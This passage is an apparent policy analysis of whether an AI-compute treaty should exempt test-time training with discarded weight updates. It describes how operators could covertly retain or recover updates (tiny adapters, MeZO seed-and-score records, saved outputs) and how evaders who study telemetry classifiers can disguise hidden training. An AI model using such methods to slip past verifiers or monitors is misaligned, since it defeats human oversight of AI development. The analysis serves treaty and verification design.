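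Under this draft, an operator could return the total to zero without a reset by declaring the updated weights to be the new base weights. To prevent this, the treaty would also have to carry the old total over to each new base.

It is unclear whether the memory matrices in the saved cache of a hybrid model such as Qwen3.5 count as weights. If they do, a company that loads them for every customer would fail the duration, reuse and recoverability drafts. The treaty could avoid this by defining weights as the numbers in the declared checkpoint, plus any numbers the operator adds to them or replaces them with. Adapters and the altered layers in TTT-E2E would then count, while DeltaNet's matrices, which start at zero for each text, would not. However, a developer could then build a model with a very large memory of this kind and keep it permanently outside the rule.

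### Capping and approving an exemption

The 17-minute example is also a problem for the reuse and recoverability drafts, since an operator could spend 10^25 FLOP on a single task and then delete everything. Both would need a compute limit, and the natural choice is 10^22 FLOP because the MIRI draft already does not restrict smaller runs. But with that limit, the exemption would not affect any single run. It would matter only when the treaty added runs together, to determine which updates count toward the same total. The cumulative compute draft specifies this directly, so it may be the simplest of the four to fit into the existing text.

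Timing is another reason to prefer a running total. Under the MIRI draft, an operator must get approval before a large run begins. Under the other three drafts, whether an update counts as training depends partly on what the operator does afterwards. A session might look exempt for 29 days and become training on the last day, when the operator decides to save the weights. A treaty could count the whole session once the operator saves the weights, but approval would then come too late to prevent anything. An operator knows the running total at every step and can ask for approval before it crosses a threshold. The total still depends on whether each claimed reset really happened.

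Negotiators could also approve update procedures instead of individual updates, as the EU and the FDA do for changes that a company plans in advance. Under the MIRI draft, a technical body may approve small changes to a training procedure before a run starts. It may also create exceptions for activities that its director considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes them. According to MIRI's summary, the body could update most definitions without a formal amendment. The body could therefore authorize one kind of test-time training for a particular service, with a fixed reset schedule and a maximum amount of computation per task, and revise the terms as the methods improved.

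## Are discarded updates harmless enough to leave unregulated?

Even with clear wording and a fixed reset schedule, an exemption for temporary updates needs a justification. Nobody seems to have published a full defence of one, but the stated aims of the MIRI draft suggest this argument:

1. The purpose of the treaty is to stop AI systems from becoming more capable.
2. Capability keeps growing only if new gains build on earlier ones.
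3. A reset to the base weights stops temporary updates from building on each other.
4. The treaty can therefore permit temporary updates.

### The case for an exemption

Scher and colleagues want to halt dangerous advances in capability while keeping current, safe AI applications available. Their treaty would accept roughly the present level of capability and prevent growth beyond it, so a reset matters. Suppose the hypothetical assistant scores 50 on an ability scale, training on a task adds 0.1 points, and gains simply add up. Version A, which resets, scores 50.1 on every task. Version B scores 50.1 on the first task and 150 on the thousandth. Real gains wouldn't add up so neatly, and forgetting could cancel many of them, but version A can't accumulate any gains because it resets after each task.

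An operator also has to repeat the computation for a temporary gain each time someone wants it, but computes a lasting update only once, and then every copy has it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that if a model needs 100 times as much computation per task, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once, so a new ability spreads more slowly. The same is true of test-time training. The image method of Sun and colleagues can take 640 times as long as ordinary use, so chips that could run a million copies of the classifier would manage only about 1,600.

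There are also practical reasons to exempt discarded updates. Without an exemption, the memory updates in a hybrid model like Qwen3.5 might count as training, and inspectors would have to look into customers' sessions to measure them. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to communications surveillance. Scher and colleagues designed their draft around training partly because controls on inference would be more invasive.

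The exemption would also keep safety tests of the base weights relevant, because every session starts from those weights and no user can leave a harmful change behind for the next user.

### When one answer is enough

Some harms need only one success, so if an adapted model works out how to carry out a devastating attack, deleting the adapter a minute later hardly matters. Yuksekgonul and colleagues designed TTT-Discover to find one good solution, and that solution remains after the weights are reset.

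A solution can also contribute to AI development. TTT-Discover produced a faster program for AI chips, and a similar speed-up in the right program would make later training cheaper. Scher and colleagues are particularly concerned about AI that can do much of the work of AI research, because better algorithms could make up for limits on hardware. If such a model existed, they would want controls on inference as well as training. Their draft already restricts research on more efficient training methods, whatever tools the researchers use. A persistence rule therefore wouldn't make that research legal, but it would leave a useful tool for it unregulated.

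The danger an exemption adds depends on how much more a model can do with weight updates than without them, since the treaty would permit the model to run without them anyway. The measured gains from updates were large for TTT-Discover's chip program, tiny on the Erdős problem and moderate on BIG-Bench Hard, where accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%.

A gain of seven points can matter because small gains multiply over long tasks. If a task had ten independent steps, each as hard as an average BIG-Bench Hard question, the chance of getting every step right would rise almost fourfold, though only from 0.11% to 0.42%. The same update could therefore matter little for a model far below some dangerous ability but be enough to give that ability to a model just short of it.

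None of these experiments measured a dangerous ability, and the results may not carry over to dangerous ones. TTT-Discover needs a computer to grade its attempts, whereas much of the work on a biological weapon would probably depend on slow laboratory experiments. Attacks on software are easier to check automatically, so large gains seem more likely there.

A defender of the exemption can reply that a model so close to catastrophe is already too dangerous to run, because a determined user could cause one with frozen weights and more attempts. This reply is reasonable and fits the MIRI draft, which permits inference only on the assumption that existing models are safe to use. But it means the exemption is safe only if the margin between what the base model can do and what would be catastrophic is larger than any gain from test-time training. Nobody has measured the largest possible gain, and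 it could grow without warning. Scher and colleagues describe innovations that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning as a major risk to their agreement, partly because they could arrive suddenly.

### Safeguards tested on different weights

A model that takes ten gradient steps before answering differs from the one that evaluators tested. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that test-time training can weaken a language model's safety guardrails, even though the system discards the updated weights afterwards.

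Wilf-Townsend worries about changes such as new abilities and weakened safeguards. Resetting the weights makes these changes shorter-lived, but it can't undo an answer that a user has already received.

Prompts also change a model's behaviour for the length of a session, and no treaty proposal treats a prompt as training. Developers test for hostile prompts before release. They could test for hostile adaptation too, so the fact that safeguards haven't been tested against it isn't a decisive reason to ban temporary updates. However, evaluators would have to test the update procedure on the kinds of data users might supply, as well as testing the base weights, which removes some of the convenience that made the exemption attractive.

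How much this problem matters depends on what the treaty is for. A chatbot that answers a question it should have refused is no closer to superintelligence, which is the MIRI draft's main concern. Scher and colleagues also observe that in 2025 people could already get around the guardrails of leading models with carefully written prompts. A treaty that relied on guardrails to prevent misuse would therefore have a problem even without test-time training.

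### A session as long as a training run

A reset prevents accumulation between sessions, but within a session every step builds on the one before. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, whose history Ord recounts. Its network began by playing at random. The program used the network to search through possible moves, which gave better play than the network alone, then trained the network to predict the results of the search, and repeated this. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it could beat that version 100 games to zero. It kept improving until about day 40.

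If DeepMind had called all of this one task, "find strong Go moves", and deleted the network on day 40, none of it would have counted as training under a persistence rule with no limit on session length. Go is a narrow game with a clear winner, and Ord considers it far from certain that a similar loop would work for language models. Such a loop might stop producing improvements early or require years of engineering.

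Long sessions with language models are already affordable. A TTT-Discover run of 50 steps costs about $500 and uses at most 5 × 10^20 FLOP. At the same rate, 1,000 steps would cost about $10,000 and might reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for monitoring in the MIRI draft. Ten thousand steps would cost about $100,000 and might reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit on post-training in both the MIRI draft and the If Anyone Builds It version. Because the estimate of computation is too high, reaching those levels would actually cost more, but probably still little for a large company or a state.

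It is unclear whether a model would keep improving for that long. It would also become specialised. If it specialised in the Erdős problem, a defender could reasonably say that the result was a very good solver of one problem and not a more capable AI in general. But a model that specialised in a task like "run our research department" would be broadly capable. An unlimited exemption therefore can't be justified, because it would permit the growth that the treaty is supposed to prevent, as long as it happened in a single session.

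### More capability from the same weights

Models can also become more capable in use without any weight updates. They can reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. By Ord's rule of thumb, multiplying the computation at inference by ten is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in the computation for initial training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling, and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like a model trained with

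10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP

That is about 600 times the ceiling, and no weight has changed.

The main limit on replacing training with inference is that the gains level off. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that for most abilities this happens once 100 to 1,000 times more inference has replaced about 100 times more training. Mathematics and coding level off later, when 100,000 to a million times more inference has replaced 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. Ord wrote in early 2025 that AI companies were quickly finding ways to use more inference before reaching a plateau.

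Ansari's *Beyond Training*, from September 2026, builds on this criticism of rules about training. Besides extra inference, it identifies two ways capability can shift from training to use: software that gives a model tools and persistent memory, and compression that lets strong models run on consumer hardware. Ansari cites critics including Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between training computation and risk is too unstable for a fixed threshold, and Watson, who wants regulators to weigh several sources of capability together. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful for a first screening but aren't enough on their own.

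If these critics are right, a line between lasting and temporary updates could be perfectly enforceable and still miss much of what matters. A rule that counted every weight update as training would miss it too. The criticism applies to training rules in general, so it gives no particular reason to restrict temporary updates. It even slightly strengthens the case for exempting them, because if an operator may let a frozen model make 25,600 attempts at a problem, it seems arbitrary to forbid 50 gradient steps between attempts.

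Part of Ansari's analysis counts against the exemption. Ansari argues that a rule covering only training, or only inference, works as long as operators can't easily shift the regulated activity to the other stage. An exemption for temporary updates would make the shift very easy, because operators could carry on with gradient descent and call it inference. Ansari's scheme doesn't deal with this case. Ansari compares ways to verify training and inference on the assumption that inference "does not produce gradients", which is false for test-time training.

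### Caps, tests and limits

A treaty could keep the exemption and attach conditions to it. Three conditions seem most useful, and each deals with different problems.

| Condition | One dangerous answer | Untested safeguards | Very long session | Extra inference with frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on computation per session | Helps if the cap is low | No help | Solves it | No help |
| Evaluation of adapted models | Shows how large the gains are | Helps | Helps if repeated during the session | Helps if testers use as much inference as users can |
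| Limits on what may be adapted | Helps if they exclude methods like TTT-Discover | Helps a little | No help | No help |

The effect of a cap on computation depends heavily on its level. A cap at the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP would be loose. A cap of 10^19 FLOP would be much stricter, but it would still allow training an adapter for an ARC puzzle, or training a model with 8 billion weights for a month on everything it processed at 50 tokens per second. It would stop TTT-Discover before the end of its 50 steps, unless the estimate of that method's computation is more than 50 times too high.

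A fixed cap restricts large models more. For a model with a trillion weights, the same month of reading would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, far over the stricter cap. A cap could instead be a share of the computation used to train the original model. Pistillo and Villalobos propose something similar for fine-tuning, which they would count towards a training threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original computation. They chose 15% because general performance improves measurably, by about 2%, at around that point.

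A limit of 15% of the original training computation would be far too generous for temporary updates. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and 15% of that is 7.5 times the draft's limit on post-training. A share based on general ability is the wrong measure for methods that specialise. TTT-Discover set records with at most 0.01% of the original computation because it needed to improve at only one problem.

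Whatever its level, the cap should count the attempts a model generates as well as the gradient steps, or it would miss much of the work in reinforcement learning. It also needs a rule about consecutive sessions, because an operator could reset the weights at the cap and preserve some of the progress by putting the best solutions into the next session's prompt.

Commercial providers already have many of the systems needed to enforce a cap. All four large providers that Ansari examined limit each customer's usage, though a customer could still spread the work over many accounts. Under a treaty, the suspected party may also be a government with its own data centres. Ansari rates 17 of 20 ways to govern inference as inadequate against such an operator. The other three, including usage limits, offer only partial protection.

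**Evaluation of adapted models.** Antonelli and colleagues want security evaluations to test how well models withstand their own weight updates. Version A of the assistant produces a new adapted model for each query, so nobody can evaluate every one before it answers. Evaluators could instead use the declared update procedure to adapt the base weights to a range of tasks, then test the resulting models.

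Random sampling would be a poor way to find rare problems. If one adaptation in 1,000 produced a dangerous model, a random sample of 100 would include no dangerous ones about 90% of the time, and evaluators would need to test roughly 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. They would do better to search deliberately for the worst cases, although finding none would not prove that none exist.

The value of testing also depends on who does it. According to Ansari, providers already offer tools that report evaluation results, but the reports depend on the provider's honesty and don't prove that the tested model is the one in service. Ansari considers evaluation more useful in an international agreement than in domestic regulation because states in a treaty could set up a shared body to run the tests. Temporary updates would make this body's job easier than lasting ones. Wilf-Townsend suggests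 that regulators may need to examine each user's version of a model that keeps learning, which would reduce privacy somewhat. If every session starts from the same weights, evaluators can learn a good deal by testing one model with one procedure and their own data.

**Limits on what may be adapted.** Wilf-Townsend leaves open whether a rule could allow some kinds of learning and forbid others. The simplest limit would be on the number of weights a session may update, but it probably wouldn't achieve much. TTT-Discover beat the best human results on several problems by training a low-rank adapter of rank 32. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, such an adapter has about 262,000 trainable numbers, or 1.6% as many as the matrix itself.

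Limiting the training method looks more promising. A treaty could exempt updates that train a model to predict the text it is reading, as TTT-E2E does, but not reinforcement learning on a single problem. Document reading would be unaffected, but TTT-Discover and TTRL would need approval. This would restrict the kind of training that produced TTT-Discover's useful results in mathematics and biology. Scher and colleagues want explicit exceptions for safe, application-specific work, which could include approved scientific problems.

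Operators could also keep their most important safeguards outside the weights. Ansari notes that a separate content filter, access controls and the power to suspend an account can keep working after someone modifies a model, whereas a refusal learned in training may not. These safeguards are good protection against customers who misuse a service, but not against an operator who turns the filter off.

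None of these conditions limits how much inference an operator can run with frozen weights. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert extra inference into an equivalent amount of training. In their framework, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request. If a developer raised that to 10^14 FLOP, the regulator would treat the model as if it had been trained with about 10^26 FLOP. They acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce for mathematics and coding, where hundreds of much smaller models could become relevant.

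Ord's deeper concern is that training thresholds identify dangerous models, while a threshold that includes inference depends on how someone uses a model, which is harder to govern. As an alternative, Ord tentatively suggests a lower training threshold for models that developers have prepared to benefit from large amounts of inference. This would keep the rule focused on models, but the line would be less clear.

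A cap on test-time training already regulates how models are used. To enforce it, inspectors would have to know how much computation each session used, and they could apply the same measurement to sessions with frozen weights. Extending the cap to those sessions might be a fairly small technical step, but it would be a much larger political one, because the treaty would then limit how much computation anyone could use to run an existing model in a session, which the MIRI draft has so far avoided.

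## What would have to be saved to keep a discarded update?

An exemption for temporary updates makes sense only if the updates really are temporary. A reset doesn't erase anything the operator saved beforehand, which could be a full copy of the altered weights, a compressed delta, an adapter, or the recipe for computing the update again. These range from hundreds of gigabytes to a few dozen bytes, so a verifier can't rely on looking for large files.

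### Full copies, deltas and adapters

Each weight in a model commonly takes up 16 bits (2 bytes), so a full copy of a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB. That copy is enough to use the model. To resume training exactly where it stopped, an operator who uses Adam would also need the optimizer state, which stores two 4-byte numbers per weight and adds another 560 GB.

A delta has one entry for every weight, so before compression it is as large as the model. But fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, and much of the detail in those changes doesn't matter. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) describes a method that drops 95% of the entries in the delta of a model with 7 billion weights and stores the rest in 4 bits each instead of 16. This makes the delta 20 × 4 = 80 times smaller, or about 175 MB. The model rebuilt from it averaged 45.57 on benchmarks, compared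 with 45.37 for the original fine-tuned model.

A delta is harder to compress when it comes from more training. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *D-QRELO* that existing methods fail on models fine-tuned with large datasets, because more training data makes the delta's entries larger and less predictable. A brief update on a single query should be among the easiest to compress, though this is an inference from their result.

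Deltas from reinforcement learning are small for a different reason. Rounding erases most of the weight changes. Suppose a training step changes a weight of about 0.02 by 0.000001. In the usual 16-bit format, the available values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so the stored weight changes in only about one case in 120. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that about 99% of the changes in each step disappear this way. A file listing only the weights that did change is over 100 times smaller than the full model and can be used to rebuild it bit for bit. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) uses the same approach. Both systems are designed to send new weights quickly to the machines that generate a model's practice attempts.

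Over a whole training run, more of the weights change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared released models before and after training and found that reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. However, supervised updates are more redundant. According to *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025), dropping part of a supervised update barely affects performance, while dropping part of a reinforcement learning update clearly hurts it. Both kinds of update therefore compress well, but by different methods.

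An adapter is small from the start. For a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, an adapter of rank r stores r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. On Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, a rank-1 adapter on every attention and MLP matrix has about 2.6 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter has about 42 million, which take up 84 MB at 16 bits each. A full copy of the model is about 190 times larger.

### Updates of 26 bytes

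Some useful adapters are far smaller than that. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method that starts from a fixed set of random matrices. Training adjusts only a short list of numbers that determines how much of each matrix goes into the update, and many layers can share the same list. Anyone who has the base model and the random matrices can rebuild the whole update from the list.

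They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on difficult math problems and tested it on six benchmarks. The first and last rows below come from another team's earlier tests.

| Numbers trained | Size at 16 bits | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40.3% |
| 13 | 26 bytes | 50.1% |
| 196 | 392 bytes | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion weights | 15 GB | 55.2% |

Training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the improvement from training every weight. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, training 13 numbers gave 91% accuracy with reinforcement learning but only 83% with supervised training.

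Morris and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much information a model has to absorb. In supervised training, it learns the wording of each example answer along with the method. In reinforcement learning, the useful information is in the reward, and a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit. Their GSM8K run made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so it produced 90,000 rewards containing at most 11 KB of information.

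These results don't mean 26 bytes can hold a large body of new knowledge. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities the base model already has. Qwen models may have seen similar problems during their original training, and Llama models needed larger updates for the same task. But bigger models needed smaller updates to get most of the benefit, so useful updates may keep shrinking as models grow.

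### Recomputing an update from its inputs

An operator can also keep the inputs to an update and not the update itself. The delta is a function of four things:

delta = f(base weights, data, random seed, settings)

In the two-weight network, the delta from the first query was (−0.02, −0.06). Anyone can recompute it from the base weights (2, 1), the input (1, 3), the right answer 4 and the learning rate 0.01. In a real system, the operator keeps the base weights anyway, and the seed and settings fit in a short file. The data is the only sizable addition. At about 4 bytes per token, 10,000 tokens of text take up 40 KB, whether the model has 8 billion weights or 70 billion.

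*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post on verifying limits on training, similarly states that a gradient can in principle be compressed without loss to the size of the data used to compute it. A 100 GB gradient computed from 100 KB of text could therefore be compressed by a factor of a million.

A recipe saves storage but not computation, because the operator has to run the training again. A model with 8 billion weights would need about 5 seconds on an H100 at top speed for a single pass over a 100,000-token query. Repeating a TTT-Discover run would cost another $500. Under a treaty that measures computation, recomputing an update from saved queries is new training that inspectors can count when it happens, whereas reusing a saved delta requires no further training.

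Repeating a computation doesn't always give the same numbers, because computers round after every addition and different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back to 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained models with the same software, data order and random seed on three types of Nvidia chip and got different weights.

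Exact replay is possible with extra effort. Srivastava and colleagues achieved it by recording which way the first chip rounded certain results, though their largest model had only 117 million weights. *Hawkeye* (2026) shows how to reproduce a chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor if the type of chip is known. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any step bit for bit on common hardware. They had to fix the order of every sum, the order of the training data and the order in which machines combined their results. They also had to replace the random number generators, since the same seed gives different numbers on different makers' chips. Training ran about five times slower than with standard optimized software.

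An operator who wants to recover an update usually doesn't need an exact match, though one helps an inspector who wants to confirm a declared computation. Srivastava and colleagues note that models trained on different chips can have similar overall accuracy even when their individual predictions differ. Replay is therefore still useful when rounding errors make it less exact, and a treaty shouldn't rely on those errors to prevent recovery.

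### Training runs stored as seeds and scores

Some training methods leave a record as small as a recipe that can restore the update without repeating the training. The best-known example is MeZO, which Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*. MeZO has no backward pass. At each step it does the following:

1. It uses a random seed to generate a direction, which is a list with one random number for each weight.
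2. It moves the weights slightly in that direction and measures the loss, then moves them slightly in the opposite direction and measures the loss again.
3. It divides the difference between the two losses by the distance between the two positions. The result is a single number, the slope.
4. It moves the weights by −(learning rate × slope) along the direction.

In the two-weight network, suppose the random direction is (1, −1) and the test moves have size 0.1. At (2.1, 0.9), the output for the first query is 4.8 and the loss is 0.64. At (1.9, 1.1), the output is 5.2 and the loss is 1.44. The slope is (0.64 − 1.44) / 0.2 = −4. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weights are (2.04, 0.96), and the output improves from 5 to 4.92. This step is less efficient than ordinary gradient descent, which reached 4.80, but it needs much less memory.

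Anyone who has the base weights and the learning rate needs only the seed and the slope to reconstruct the step. They can regenerate the direction (1, −1) from the seed, multiply it by 0.04 and add the result to the base weights to get (2.04, 0.96). They don't need the query or its answer.

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 66 billion weights for 20,000 steps. One master seed generates the seeds for all the steps, and each step's slope takes 2 bytes, so a record of the whole run takes about 40 KB. A full copy of the model would take 132 GB. Rebuilding the weights from the record requires no training data and no runs of the model. At each step, the original training performed about 4 operations per weight for every token it read, while the rebuild needs only a few operations per weight, however many tokens were read. If each step read 1,000 tokens, rebuilding would take roughly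 a thousand times less arithmetic than the training did. Recovering the update would therefore add very little to the total under a treaty that counted only computation.

MeZO has practical drawbacks. On a model with 13 billion weights, it matched ordinary fine-tuning or came within 1% of it on 7 of 11 tasks, but on another it scored at most 69.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 83.9%. It also took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for ordinary fine-tuning, although each step was faster.

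Later work on evolution strategies has made this kind of training more competitive. An evolution strategy makes many randomly altered copies of a model, scores each on a task, and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well. The system can regenerate each alteration from its random seed, so it stores only the seeds and scores. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 altered copies per round. On an arithmetic puzzle, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights improved from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best result with standard reinforcement learning was 55.1%. At 2 bytes each, the scores from 1,000 rounds of 30 copies would take up about 60 KB.

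Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning now perform roughly equally on GSM8K. In *DART-ES* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues found that a refined evolution strategy averaged 73.53% across five base models, compared with 73.26% for a standard reinforcement learning method. They also tested the evolution strategy on a model with 14 billion weights.

Separate machines can pool what they learn in the same way. *Federated Full-Parameter Tuning of Billion-Sized Language Models* (2023) describes a system in which several participants jointly tune all of a model's weights while exchanging less than 18 KB of seeds and numbers. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) have their machines share only scores. But to train a small language model from scratch, they needed very large populations and used up to 1,048,576 altered copies of the model per step.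 At 2 bytes per score, 1,000 steps of that size would leave a record of about 2 GB. Very small records therefore seem to work for fine-tuning but probably wouldn't be enough for training a capable model from scratch.

### How long each form takes to transfer

The forum post suggests limiting each server rack's connections to 100 KB/s, which it estimates is close to the minimum that current text services need. At that speed, a transfer could take anywhere from a fraction of a second to weeks, depending on its size.

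| What the operator saves | Size | Time at 100 KB/s |
|---|---|---|
| All weights of a 70-billion-weight model | 140 GB | 16 days |
| Changes from one reinforcement learning step on that model | At most 1.4 GB | 4 hours |
| Compressed delta for a 7-billion-weight model | 175 MB | 29 minutes |
| Rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model | 84 MB | 14 minutes |
| 10,000 tokens of training text | 40 KB | 0.4 seconds |
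| MeZO record for a 66-billion-weight model | 40 KB | 0.4 seconds |
| 13 trained numbers | 26 bytes | Less than a millisecond |

A slow connection is thus a serious obstacle to moving full copies, but it does little about recipes or the smallest adapters.

### Do separately computed deltas add up?

One saved delta preserves what the model learned on one task. A treaty has more reason for concern if an operator can save thousands of them and combine them into a much more capable model. The basic method is simple addition:

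merged weights = base weights + scale × (delta 1 + delta 2 + ...)

If every temporary update is a single plain gradient step from the same base weights, the sum of the deltas exactly equals the update from one ordinary training step on all the queries together. So 1,000 deltas amount to only one step of training on a large batch. A second step would need gradients computed at the merged weights, and version A of the hypothetical assistant never computes those because it always returns to W0.

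With ten steps per query, each delta contains more learning, but the later steps depend on changes that the other copies of the model didn't share. Research on distributed training shows how far apart copies can drift before merging them stops working. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained eight copies of a language model on different data, each for 500 steps alone. They then averaged the eight deltas, used the average to update a shared model, and restarted every copy from that model. They repeated this 128 times.

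Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The final model's perplexity was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training on the same amount of data, in which the machines communicated at every step. The separate copies therefore did slightly better while communicating 500 times less. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method in which the copies don't have to wait for each other, and reports performance comparable to conventional training.

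Merging works less well when the copies train alone for longer, especially if the model is large. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that 1,000 steps between merges made little difference to a model with 160 million weights but noticeably hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) explains that the copies' changes can also interfere with one another, and that this gets worse as the number of copies rises. The paper borrows a technique from model merging that reduces the loss, and tests it with up to 128 copies. Combining the assistant's 1,000 queries would be like merging 1,000 copies.

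All these systems depend on repeated merging. Douillard and colleagues describe a single merge at the end of training as sub-optimal, but an operator can do only a single merge if every session starts from the same fixed base. To build on that merge, the operator would have to start new sessions from the merged weights. A verifier who could confirm that every session started from the declared base weights would therefore rule out most of the accumulation, even without knowing whether the operator had saved any deltas.

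Merging is particularly difficult after long, independent runs of reinforcement learning. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, merged two models that different developers had trained from the same base model with 7 billion weights. The base model scored 71.5% on a mathematics benchmark, and the two trained models scored 72.5% and 80.1%. Averaging the trained models' weights gave a model that scored 63.0%. A merging method designed for this problem reached 70.8%, still below the base. The researchers found that the deltas of such models were nearly at right angles to each other, which suggests that the runs had produced different ways of solving the problems.

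Deltas from supervised training often combine better than those from reinforcement learning. In the same experiments, two models with supervised training scored 86.8% and 86.2% on GSM8K, and averaging their weights raised the score to 94.2%. Results for a pair of smaller models were mixed. Reinforcement learning therefore produces the updates that are easiest to store but, when the runs are long and separate, hardest to combine. More frequent merging seems to help. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* describes a version of DiLoCo for reinforcement learning that repeatedly merges compressed deltas. This version performed as well as standard DiLoCo on four models.

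### Outputs as training data

An operator who saves an adapted model's answers can keep much of what it learned, even after deleting its weights, deltas and seeds. Suppose a model trains on a hard problem, finds a good solution, and then resets. If the operator trains the base model on that solution and the reasoning behind it, the base model may learn to solve similar problems without the discarded update. AlphaGo Zero likewise learned from the results of its own search.

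This route fits reinforcement learning especially well. The forum post notes that most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating and scoring attempts, and it cites evidence that training on only the most informative 5% of attempts works about as well. If each of TTT-Discover's 25,600 attempts at a problem is 20,000 tokens long, the most informative 5% would take up about 100 MB.

Training on those attempts would also take little computation compared with producing them. Generating a token takes 2 operations per weight and training on it takes 6. If the original computation included both, one later training pass over 5% of the tokens would use 5% × 6/8, or slightly less than 4%, of that amount. A treaty that counted only the later training would leave out more than 96% of the computation used to produce the new model.

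It is unclear how much of a discarded adapter's skill a later model would gain from training on the adapter's attempts. The later model would have different weights, and the attempts might teach it one solution without the general ability to find others. Operators can also train on the outputs of a model whose weights never changed, so temporary updates matter here only as far as they improve the outputs.

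### What "discarded" has to cover

The recoverability draft is too strict, because a chat service that stored its users' conversations would fail it. Its weaker wording rules out only copies of the updated weights or the delta. That is too loose, because a MeZO record is neither, yet it can be used to restore the weights with almost no computation.

A better test might count an update as discarded if nothing the operator keeps would let anyone recover the updated weights, or something close to them, with much less computation than the update originally took. Keeping a full copy, a compressed delta, an adapter, or a list of seeds and scores would fail this test, as would keeping another model with the update merged into it. Keeping conversations would pass, because the operator would have to repeat the training to recover the update, and the treaty could count that training then.

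One gap would remain in this test: an operator could keep one useful document, recompute the same update from it at the start of every customer's session, and reset the weights each time. Each update would be temporary, but together they would have the same effect as a lasting one. The treaty could address this by adding the reuse draft's condition, which ties each update to a single task.

The other gap is that an operator can't be expected to delete outputs, because customers have paid for them. The treaty could instead count the computation that produced the outputs towards any model later trained on them, much as the European Commission's guidelines do for synthetic data. If a model were trained on the best TTT-Discover attempts, the computation for all 25,600 attempts would then count towards it.

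A 40 KB list of numbers could be an ordinary log or the complete record of a fine-tuning run, and an inspector couldn't tell which from its size. A list of seeds and losses can restore the weights without the training data if the session used MeZO or an evolution strategy, but not if it used ordinary gradient descent. Operators would therefore have to declare which training method each session used before inspectors could judge which of its records matter.

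## Can records of computation show that an update was discarded?

If an operator declares that a session used ordinary gradient descent and then reset the weights, an inspector can check the declaration against sensor records of the chip's activity. The inspector can also repeat part of the work in the operator's log to see whether it gives the same results. Both methods can provide good evidence of what the computer calculated, but it is much harder to establish what the operator saved.

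### What sensors can detect

Nvidia's chips already report figures such as power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether nine of these signals, read once a second, are enough to tell whether a chip is training a model. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Their classifier, which labels short stretches of each recording, was right 98.2% of the time. The readings contain no weights, data or code, and taking them doesn't noticeably slow the chip.

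The classifier works partly because training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, and so uses more energy.

Rahman and Tajdari also wrote programs that disguised training as other work. The classifier detected every disguise it had been trained on. On unfamiliar disguises, its accuracy averaged 95.2% when the evader knew nothing about how the classifier worked, but fell to between 43% and 87% when the evader had studied it. It was most accurate on training spread over several chips, where it detected at least 99.6% of the disguised runs. Temporary updates often need much less hardware than that, and an adapter for one ARC puzzle, for example, needs only a single chip.

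The classifier also raised false alarms, labelling about 3% of the stretches without training as training. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips doing only inference would produce about 300 false alarms every half minute, although a regulator could reduce the number by setting a stricter threshold.

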